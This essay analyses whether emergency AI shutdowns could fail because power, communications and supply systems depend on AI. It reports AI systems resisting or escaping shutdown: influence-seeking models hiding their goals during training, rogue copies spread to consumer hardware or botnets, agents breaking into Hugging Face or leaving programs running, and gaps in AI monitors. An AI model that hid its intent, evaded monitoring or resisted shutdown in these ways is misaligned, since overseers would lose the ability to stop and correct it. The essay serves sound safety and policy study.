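# Circular Dependence in an Emergency AI Shutdown: When Power, Communications and Supply Systems Run on AI

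## What an AI shutdown needs in order to work

An emergency AI shutdown, or halt, stops AI systems across a whole provider, a country or a larger area. Somebody has to order the halt, deliver the order, carry it out and keep it in force. All of this depends on electricity, communications and supply systems that increasingly use AI themselves. If switching off the AI also disables those systems, the halt may fail, or it may do so much damage that the government reverses it.

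Suppose a government orders a company to stop a model. The order goes to staff at the data centre where the model runs, through a messaging service that runs on servers in the same building. The order arrives because the service is still working. Once the staff cut the power, they cannot report that the machines have stopped or ask whether the order also covers the hall next door, and nobody outside can send them a correction. If they doubt the order and want to check it before cutting the power, they have to use the same service, on machines that the suspect model may be able to reach.

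The messaging service is part of the *shutdown path*, which consists of the people, links, credentials, equipment and power needed to carry out a halt, from the order to the confirmation.

### The stages of a halt

The people in charge of a shutdown have to detect the danger, decide to act, authenticate the order, transmit it, stop the computing, confirm that it has stopped, and keep it stopped. Writers on incident response mostly use fewer stages. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists detect, understand, decide and intervene, and notes that these steps may overlap, since an automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. The longer list is useful here because dependence on AI may disable one stage and leave the others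 intact.

Detection works only if a warning reaches someone who can act on it in time. AI now provides part of that warning. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Anthropic's figures, which Axios also gives, monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in every one of ten trials and reliably caught only eight. The monitor is itself a model, so if the shutdown order covers it, responders lose it just when they need to know whether other agents are still active.

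An AI shutdown needs a person with the authority to order it and a threshold for using that authority. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that neither governments nor companies are well prepared for loss of control, which they define as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Governments and developers have no common framework for such an incident and do not agree on which capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs to watch. Detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside validation, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Companies' safety frameworks have no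 consistent approach to escalation, and there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may also come too late if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition with criteria for detection, escalation protocols that developers rehearse regularly, and rapid, flexible containment measures. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is the kind of threshold they found missing, but it binds only OpenAI and covers only its own agents, so it falls far short of a threshold for a national halt.

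Legal authority is just as uneven. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of powers to stop AI systems, lists instruments ranging from a power to require the suspension of running systems to frameworks that give outside authorities no say. In the United States, the proposed Kill Switch Act would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to shut systems off, but the bill had stalled by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

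People who receive emergency messages need a way to authenticate them that an impostor cannot imitate and that does not run through the systems under suspicion, such as a code on paper or a call to a number both sides already know. A forged shutdown order could do great damage by itself, and so could a forged message that the emergency is over.

Transmitting a shutdown order requires a working link from the person who decides to every site that must act, with power at both ends. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers during a massive cyberattack, which turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Many participants concluded that the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They also thought the government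 had a poor ability to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls, and asked for a list of what to unplug. These are informed opinions from a two-hour game in which nobody tested any equipment. Still, if people with this much experience had to ask for such a list, it probably does not exist in a form they could use.

Stopping an AI system's computing requires knowing where the machines are and having access to them or their power supply. For a single building this "could be trivially easy", as the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer put it in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) agree in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as they stay inside data centres. If a system has spread across personal computers, they doubt that a shutdown is technically feasible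 at all, and the last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. That would also disable many of the systems needed to carry out the shutdown, which is why circular dependence is a problem for wide shutdowns rather than for those confined to data centres.

According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government used an export-control order in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order went to a single company that complied, over communications that nobody had attacked. The case is good evidence that a government can switch off a provider's model under these favorable conditions, but weak evidence about any others. It also shows that a shutdown may affect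 more users than the order covers.

Confirming that an AI system has stopped requires evidence from outside that system. An agent may have started a program that keeps running after the agent has ended, so *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes and pending tasks and checks that the agent's access permissions are gone. The agents must not be able to alter the verifier's criteria or records, and when the danger is immediate, the check should follow the shutdown rather than delay it. Even a verified shutdown does not stop every effect of an agent's earlier actions. For example, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent (Gulf News, *AI's kill switch*).

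Keeping the halt in force requires staff, power, communications and political support for as long as the danger lasts. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as a runaway interaction between several systems, from cases where a system works to escape control. In an accident, an automatic cut-off can break the connection and reset quickly. Against a system trying to escape, the authorities have to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting the measures early puts everyone back where they were before the halt. Such a system might have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, ready to restart, and nobody can say beforehand how long the search for them would take.

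### Blocking and costly dependence

A *circular dependence* exists when a shutdown relies on a system that cannot work without the AI being shut down. The messaging service in the opening case may contain no AI, and fails only because it shares a building with the model. Whether it fails depends on the *shutdown scope*, the set of systems that the order covers. If the order covers one model, the staff can end that model's processes and leave the messaging service running. If it covers the whole data centre, the messaging service goes down too, and the people using it lose contact whether or not it uses AI.

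Circular dependence takes two forms. A *blocking dependence* stops people from ordering, carrying out or confirming the halt. For example, staff may never receive the order, or may be unable to open the door to the power room because the access system has gone down. A *damaging dependence* lets the halt happen but damages essential services, which creates pressure to reverse the halt. If a medicine wholesaler uses a model to place its orders, the model stops on command, but pharmacies then begin to run short.

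Individual firms already face the problem of depending on systems that would be disruptive to switch off. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asks developers to check which other components and business processes use a function before providing a way to switch it off, and to prepare measures to compensate for its loss. For a country, the same check would have to cover thousands of firms. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows built on it "could be disrupted overnight". This is a vendor's opinion, offered without measurements, but the mechanism is not in doubt. It is less clear how many of those workflows are essential.

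A costly dependence can become a blocking one. This may happen physically, when the damage spreads to the shutdown path. For example, the halt might disrupt freight, including fuel for the generators of a telephone network that carries calls between the crisis centre and the data centres. After some days, the halt could cut off the calls needed to enforce it, even though no AI ever ran the telephones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the resulting loop, in which a communications failure hinders the emergency response, and the delayed repairs prolong the failure. They note that such loops may stay bounded and that one has to show their strength for the particular system.

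A halt may also fail for political reasons. Ministers facing empty pharmacies can revoke the order while the danger remains, so the halt fails at its last stage even though every machine shut down as ordered. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the switch, yet be unable to use them because it lacks a workable alternative.

Leaders may not order a halt if they expect it to do too much damage. Gruetzemacher argues that the threshold for a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the harm it would do, and that leaders will act more readily if they know society can bear the consequences. By this reasoning, each essential service that comes to rely on AI raises the level of danger needed to justify a halt, unless the service can run without it. A country could then lose the practical ability to order a halt even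 if its equipment still worked.

### Three kinds of automation

How much an AI shutdown would disable a service depends on the kind of automation the service uses. Discussions often fail to distinguish between three kinds.

*Conventional automation* is control by fixed rules, equations or electromechanical devices, with no trained model. For example, devices on the North American grid automatically disconnect equipment when the frequency of the current becomes abnormal. Gruetzemacher cites these devices and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors as precedents for automatic cut-offs on AI. A simple grid relay compares a measurement with a set value and opens a switch, so it would keep working if every AI model stopped.

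*Embedded machine learning* is a model trained for one narrow task inside a single product or process. For example, a grid operator may use a model trained on past consumption and weather to estimate tomorrow's electricity demand. Such a model is often small enough to run on an ordinary server.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. It usually runs in large data centres, and users access it over a network. A utility might use one to read fault reports from the field and propose an order for repairs.

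A highly automated system may contain no AI. A power station can run for a month without manual intervention and still have no trained model in it, so a network's level of automation does not show what it would lose in a shutdown. The loss also depends on where the software runs. If the authorities close the large data centres, a utility that runs its forecasting model on a server in its own control centre can still use it, while a utility that rents computing in one of those data centres loses both the model and any conventional software it keeps there.

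### Why duration matters

A dependence on AI that is harmless for an hour can be decisive after a week. When the telephone network loses mains power, batteries and diesel generators keep its sites running, and in the first hour it does not matter whether the fuel company plans its deliveries with AI. But a site typically holds only a few days' fuel. After that, the telephones work only if a tanker arrives, which requires somebody to take the order, find a driver and plan the route. People can do all of this by hand, but it is less clear whether they can do it for every generator in a region at once. Staff also wear out, and a crew that can do a piece of software's work for one shift may not manage it for fourteen.

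Gruetzemacher expects that a disruption of digital infrastructure lasting days could cause severe supply-chain shocks or even complete supply-chain catastrophe. He concedes that there is no historical precedent, so this is a judgement about how fragile supply chains are. If he is right, the length of a shutdown matters as much as its scope. A shutdown reversed within an hour would end before most of the serious dependences could cause harm. The long shutdowns are the ones aimed at a system that resists, which are also the most dangerous for the authorities to end early.

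Some writers expect dependence on AI to grow until no society can complete a shutdown. Others think people can cut the power to a data centre without any AI, and that essential services would keep running. Among those who want to prepare, some would build *AI-free paths*, which work with every trained model switched off. Others would rely on a *weaker-model fallback*, replacing the suspect system with an older or less capable one that they trust more.

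## The view that dependence will make shutdown impossible

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that people may become too dependent on AI systems to shut them down, even if the systems are dangerous. AI systems may come to run energy grids and hold large amounts of unwritten practical knowledge, which would make them hard to replace. People would hand over more and more tasks and lose the skills to do them, so shutting the systems down would be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

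Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the same point in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article on whether states have an international duty to regulate AI. They write that once AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, it may be impossible to shut down without disrupting civilization. They concede that perhaps none of their scenarios will happen. Their legal argument rests on the precautionary principle, under which states must act against grave threats even while the science is unsettled, so it does not require the scenarios to be likely. The article therefore explains why the possibility matters but gives little help in judging how probable it is.

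### Butler and Joy

The idea is much older than AI. The English writer Samuel Butler set it out in an 1863 newspaper letter, *Darwin among the Machines*. He claimed that people were becoming more subservient to machines by the day and called for every machine to be destroyed. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that the servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country do destroy their machines, but only those invented in the previous 271 years. Even according to the treatise that persuades them, humans stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out in six weeks.

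In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired. He quoted a passage in which society becomes so complex that only machines can make the decisions that keep it running, although nobody gives them power on purpose and they do not seize it. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". The passage came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

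Both versions move quickly from the claim that people would not want to stop to the different claim that people could not stop. Much of the modern disagreement depends on this distinction.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from its modern holders, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competition rewards organisations that hand work to AI and punishes those that hold back.
2. People lose the skills to do the work by hand, and employers stop training and hiring staff for it.
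3. Organisations retire the older equipment and software that those staff used.
4. Stopping the AI comes to cost more than people believe it would cost to let it run.
5. In the end the halt itself needs AI, because people can no longer detect the danger, coordinate the shutdown or confirm it without AI.

The first four premises establish only a costly dependence, so a government that thought the danger great enough could still order the halt and bear the damage. Shutdown becomes strictly impossible only if the fifth premise also holds, because the dependence is then a blocking one.

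In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why adoption might not stop. Their broader fear is that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work in all three. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy a model for the price of the computing. Employers also face taxes and labour rules that hardly apply to software. Competition between states creates similar pressure to adopt AI.

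Kulveit and colleagues add a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop learning it and firms stop paying to train them, even though the AI cannot yet do the work. The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes the AI more necessary when it arrives. If this is right, a survey of where AI is used today would understate the problem, because skills may run short before AI is adopted.

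Retiring old equipment gets less attention in this literature, though it may be the hardest step to reverse. A medicine wholesaler's staff may remember how to place orders by hand, but they cannot do so if the old ordering software has no licence and the suppliers no longer answer telephones.

Good engineering can also remove the means of stopping a system. In *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), an essay that grew out of a discussion with officials at the British Foreign Office, Oliver Sourbut points out that software engineers work hard to eliminate any single point of failure, and even plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of their machines. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar conflict in infrastructure. If a power grid relies on an AI, an easy way to switch it off is a reliability hazard, and many people may refuse to accept it. Druzin and colleagues note that California's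 AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, but also to consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Sourbut lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to unplug, along with rapid growth in power, dangers that people fail to notice, redundancy, active defence and self-replication. He compares dependence to a bank that is "too big to fail", meaning too big to fail without hurting others. The harm a shutdown would cause makes it less attractive overall and gives everyone who would suffer a reason to resist it. That raises the question of who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is. Sourbut suspects that affection for AI companions may produce as much of this resistance as economic need.

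The cost premise rests on Gruetzemacher's point that a more damaging halt needs a greater danger to justify it. Suppose that a halt costs *C* and would remove the danger entirely, and that without it the AI will cause a loss *L* with probability *p*. A government weighing only expected losses should order the halt when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. To use invented figures, if the loss would be 20 trillion dollars and the halt costs 1 trillion, officials need to believe that the probability is above 5 percent. If growing dependence raises the cost of the halt to 5 trillion, they need to believe it is above 25 percent. Early evidence of danger is usually ambiguous, so officials who have enough to believe the probability is above 5 percent may never have enough to believe it is above 25 percent.

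### How people lose skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with little practice.

Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of loss. Manual skill decays without use, so an operator who once brought a process to its target with a few well-timed adjustments begins to overshoot and correct repeatedly. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades without frequent use, and people build it only by acting and seeing the result. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants used to arrive before their shift to get a feel for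 what the plant was doing.

Her most important point for a shutdown is that the automated plants of her time worked partly because former manual operators supervised them, and their successors would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable automation, which hardly ever needs a human, may require the most spending on human training. A firm under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut that spending.

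Measured evidence of skill loss from AI is recent and thin. The best-known study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), looked at four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of the colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the tool. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

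Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 percent. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, so a few months of part-time use may have been enough to weaken an established skill.

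The study has serious limits. It was observational and used existing records, with different patients in the two periods and no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the tool. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, so fatigue may explain part of the fall. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear with practice. Above all, the doctors could still perform colonoscopies without the tool, though less well, as one would expect if dependence made withdrawal harmful but still possible. The study did not measure Bainbridge's more worrying case, in which nobody on the staff has ever done the work unaided. It also cannot show how well grid operators would manage by hand, since their work and training are so different.

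### With and without a hostile AI

Dependence can block a shutdown even if no AI resists it, because nobody orders one. Paul Christiano describes such a world in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, and the measures gradually diverge from what people wanted. For a while people do get richer. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

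Hendrycks and colleagues add an evolutionary explanation. AI systems that people find hard to remove will tend to remain, while others get replaced. Hendrycks and colleagues call traits that make an AI hard to remove "selfish", but say the word doesn't imply intention. An AI that helps build a company so complicated that only AI can run it counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of what a human is.

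The second part of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. During training, such a system would perform well because good performance earns it a larger role, so it would be hard to tell from an honest one in tests. It would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless, so it would benefit directly from becoming indispensable. Christiano expects the breakdown to come once society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would push other systems into conditions they had not been trained for.

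This version also contains the best argument for the fifth premise. Christiano argues that whoever or whatever suppresses influence-seeking systems has to understand something that those systems do not. If the systems outthink humans, the suppression has to be automated, and the automated suppressor may start seeking influence too. OpenAI's AI monitor is a small present-day example of automated suppression, although nothing suggests that it seeks influence.

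The two versions call for different responses. If the AI does not resist, a country can withdraw it one service at a time and retrain people as it goes. If the AI gains from being indispensable, a slow withdrawal gives it time to react, and years of good service are weak evidence that it is safe. But the second version also assumes that training produces influence-seeking systems. Christiano's essay describes a mechanism for this but gives no measurements, and he admits that he does not know how often such systems would arise. He also says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

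### From shared failures to a cascade

The collapse Christiano describes requires failures to spread, and Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious on this point. They distinguish a common-mode failure, in which several services stop because they share a weakness, from a cascade, in which the failure of one service causes the failure of another. Writers on dependence often confuse the two. Both can happen at once, but correlated failures alone do not prove a cascade.

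A shutdown would deliberately cause a common-mode failure. If a grid operator, a telephone company and a hospital all rent the same model, all three lose it at the same time. The hospital may also lose power, depending on what the grid operator used the model for and whether the operator can do that work another way. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research in which failures cascade through simulated networks that depend on each other, but they insist that applying the result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its actual connections and protections. They also doubt that lasting dependence is inevitable if organisations keep human expertise and tested alternatives. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data, so it corrects the reasoning about dependence but doesn't show that real systems would keep working in a shutdown.

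### What companies said in 2026

Businesspeople describe a more modest version of the problem. Gary Barlet of Illumio, who warned that workflows could break overnight, also told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if the authorities used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that AI now exists at every level, from phones to data centres, and that anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

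All three work for companies that sell security products, and customers who fear a sudden shutdown are more likely to buy help preparing for one. They may well be right about their clients' workflows, but a broken workflow at an accounting firm is far less serious than a failed power grid. Barlet also expects clear safeguards to make organisations more confident about investing in AI. If so, a credible off switch would speed up AI adoption, which would make using the switch more disruptive.

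### What would count against each premise

The claim that competition forces companies to adopt AI is probably weakest for essential services, where it matters most. Many grid and water companies are regulated monopolies, so they won't lose customers to rivals if they keep people in the control room, though they do face pressure to cut costs. If essential services kept AI out of critical functions for years without losing money or political support, that would be evidence against the claim. The claim also has to hold for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A bad accident could interrupt adoption while people still have the old skills, though Christiano warns that fixing small failures promptly may deprive society of the larger warning it would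 need.

Skill loss is the easiest premise to test. An operator could switch off the AI without notice and measure how well the staff cope, including those hired after the AI was introduced. Good results would count strongly against the premise, as would proof that lost skills return after a few days of practice. Checking whether old equipment is still available requires an inventory and a test of each item, because a telephone exchange on a list of assets may be missing or no longer work.

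The cost premise is partly a judgement, because researchers can estimate what an outage costs but not how much danger justifies that cost. The COVID-19 lockdowns give some reason to doubt that governments always find stopping too expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that the lockdowns caused a global recession, and governments ordered them anyway. However, the danger from COVID-19 was visible in hospitals within weeks, and an AI's misbehaviour might not be. The lockdowns also left power, telephones and food distribution running, which a wide AI shutdown might not.

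A realistic drill could refute the claim that the halt itself needs AI, at least for today's systems. Participants would have to order, deliver, carry out and confirm a shutdown without access to any trained model. Few organisations seem to have tried anything comparable, even on a small scale. In a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 percent said their organisation had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells data-security products, and an untested method may still work. No drill with present systems could settle whether people would need AI to stop a system more intelligent than they are.

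## The view that shutdown does not depend on AI

The opposite view is based on the equipment that exists in 2026. The most dangerous models run in large buildings where staff can cut the power with switches that contain no trained model. If that is right, the circular dependence is mostly absent today. Society's dependence on AI services would still make a shutdown harmful, but a government can choose to accept that harm. President Trump, quoted by Axios, gave a popular version of this view when he said that people "always have something to stop them", but he did not explain what that something was.

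No single author seems to argue for the whole view, so the case for it has to draw on several. Most of them are pessimists who expect a shutdown to fail for other reasons. Their concessions carry some weight because these writers are not trying to make the problem look easy.

### From the data centre to the breaker

Nearly all AI systems now run in third-party data centres, according to Mondaq, so closing a data centre stops them. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, agrees that powerful AI now runs in company data centres, so turning off a phone does nothing to it. Neither source gives the number of data centres. Axios points out that a strong system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. But the view that shutdown does not depend on AI requires only a list of sites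 short enough for officials to keep up to date and contact everyone on it.

The companies can also stop a model without cutting its power. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI labs have some way to shut down their systems, though he thinks lawmakers may need to make this compulsory. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, let it suspend a customer's access when the law prohibits the service, without liability for the customer's losses. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira took the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models as proof that a government can pause AI.

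Access controls can also work on one agent at a time. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. An agent with such credentials stops unless somebody renews them, so a broken communications link would end its access. This works only if a person does the renewing, because a program that renews credentials automatically would keep the agent running through the emergency.

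If these controls fail, staff can disconnect the electricity. Michael Vermeer of RAND called it trivially easy to pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access at a single building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, adds that the operator has to disconnect both the main and backup supplies. An outside inspector can then check the result by measuring the site's power draw and establishing what generation it has on site, or possibly by thermal imaging. Neither Vermeer nor the paper discusses whether the disconnection needs AI. But a breaker and a power meter can both work without a trained model, so two stages of the halt, stopping the computing and confirming that it has stopped, can avoid the circular dependence.

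The claim that essential services can manage without AI has weaker support, and nobody cited here argues for it directly. It rests on the fact that electricity, telephones and freight all worked before machine learning, and that the automated plants Bainbridge described in 1983 ran on conventional automation. This history shows that such services can exist without trained models, but not that today's versions still have the equipment and staff to run without them. Mondaq advises businesses to prepare for a shutdown by arranging to switch providers, return to traditional technology or work by hand. That advice is useful only where those alternatives still exist.

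The last part of the case is that the government should weigh people's losses when deciding whether to order a halt, but none of these losses prevents an engineer from opening a breaker. Scher and Thiergart describe the loss of important non-AI computing in a disconnected building as a negative externality, meaning a harm to bystanders, and they recommend keeping such computing out of buildings that house AI chips. Where the two already share a building, the operator could unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors check with cameras. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that when an AI is switched off, something has to take over critical tasks such as driving. A car's designers can prepare for that.

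### The data-centre condition

The most direct support for this view comes from Barnett and colleagues, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who judge that a shutdown is "technically" straightforward provided the AI stays inside data centres. The word "technically" leaves open whether a shutdown would be cheap or whether any government would be willing to order it. Their short workshop paper is mainly about planned restrictions on AI and covers emergencies in an appendix. They give no test or detailed argument for their judgement, presumably because they consider it obvious.

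Success then depends on where the system is running. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic scenario in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that the authorities can easily locate. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of computers that an intruder controls remotely. Investigators might trace a system through its internet address or use tools that detect AI-written text, but finding every copy could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

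Even the optimistic scenario relies on work that governments have yet to do. Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of the measures a halt might use. They found no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting computing at the data centre itself, for example with switches that disable chips. Concentrating AI computing in a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. Controls on consumer computers, and chips that securely report their own location, do not yet have working prototypes. They call these ratings preliminary, but they treat centralised computing as a goal, while the optimistic scenario assumes it. Companies put their chips in large data centres for their own reasons, and no authority ensures that they will keep doing so.

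Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what happens when the condition fails. He set aside local measures such as cutting power to data centres and asked what the United States could quickly do alone against an AI that had spread around the world. He considered three options: nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

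Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. He also warns against crippling the computing, telecommunications and power that people might need to keep fighting the AI.

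That warning describes a circular dependence. The pulses and the internet shutdown would damage the systems needed to carry out the shutdown, while using an AI to hunt the escaped system would make the halt depend on AI directly. This dependence is mostly absent while the system is inside the data centre but returns once it leaves, so the case for an independent off switch is strongest against a system that stays where its developer put it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could leave, and might run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. This is a prediction about systems more capable than any the supplement describes in use, and it assumes that the smaller copies would still be capable enough to be dangerous.

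An AI agent can break into a distant company's computers while its model runs in the developer's data centre. Cutting power to the data centre stops the agent, but not any programs it has left behind. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance that emergency controls may need to break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because ending an agent's own processes may not be enough.

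In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping an AI agent. An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and memory. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model when the first one goes down. His conclusion seems too strong, because a harness can do little without a capable model. Stopping every provider of such models would be enough, provided the models that people run on their own machines are too weak to replace them. But that would be far more disruptive than ordering one company to stop, and it would put more of the shutdown path at risk.

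### Dependence as an excuse

Someone who accepts this case might add that worry about dependence can become an excuse for never shutting AI down. No prominent writer seems to have made that charge explicitly, though several come close. De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, writes that the kill switch exists but that nobody in AI will ever feel obliged to use it. Vermeer has explained that a company might hesitate because closing a data centre stops every customer's work there, which invites lawsuits and lost business. If the company faces no liability for failing to act, it may not be rational for it to use the switch.

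The nearest text is Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay prompted by the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. A shutdown hurts specific people, such as shareholders and customers, while its benefit, avoiding a disaster of unknown likelihood, is spread over everyone. Under those conditions, the essay warns, "you can always rationalize a delay". Its examples include NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on the launch pad as a hurricane approached. Moving the rocket would have delayed the mission, so they kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late. One reader objected that the OpenAI board had failed because it gave no convincing reason, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a real reason to do it.

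Dependence is an especially convenient reason for delay because nobody can check the claim during the emergency. A company that exaggerates the harm a halt would do also makes officials wait for stronger signs of danger before they act. The worry may still be justified, and Second Thoughts itself advises against using advanced AI in critical systems because somebody may have to switch it off. An organisation's earlier conduct is a reasonable guide to whether it is making excuses. Building and testing a fallback shows that it took its dependence seriously, while the accusation is fair if it first mentions dependence when somebody asks it to stop.

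### Replies to the case

Staff may not need AI to open a breaker, but somebody has to tell them to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that operators can disconnect a known model, but point out that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they share communications. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical engineer trying to stop GPT-4 in 2023, who might have faced dozens of separate systems around the world, uncatalogued experimental copies, and a further set run by Microsoft. Stopping them all would take contact lists, logins and messages, and the data centres being closed may host all of these.

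This blocking dependence need not involve any AI, as with the messaging service that shared a building with the model. Staff can reduce it by leaving the building that carries their messages until last, but they would still have to confirm and maintain the halt without that building. Detection at OpenAI already depends directly on AI.

A shutdown exercise could settle much of this. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to a British cyber security bill that would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported it, but the government had not endorsed it. An exercise would be informative only if people had to log in, authenticate the order and report back with the hosted services switched off. If the sites stopped and reported on time, the reply to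 this view would be wrong for those sites. The reply would hold if staff were locked out or could not reach each other.

The optimistic case describes the present and may stop being true if AI is adopted quickly. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring regime, but they say this could become impossible if sufficiently advanced models spread or if better algorithms let dangerous AI run on much less computing. Much depends on the delay between a dangerous capability appearing in a data centre and the same capability running on hardware that ordinary people own. If the delay stays at several years, the data-centre condition will hold for most emergencies, but if it falls to a few months, a halt confined to data centres will soon miss much of the danger. For essential services, the evidence would be a yearly count of the tasks that operators can no longer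 do without a trained model. A rising count would support the reply, and a stable one would weaken it.

Finally, a shutdown has to last. In 2016, users learned to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay produce offensive messages, and the company switched it off 16 hours after its release. About a week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing and had to take it down again. The first shutdown failed to last even though nothing resisted it and no essential service depended on the chatbot.

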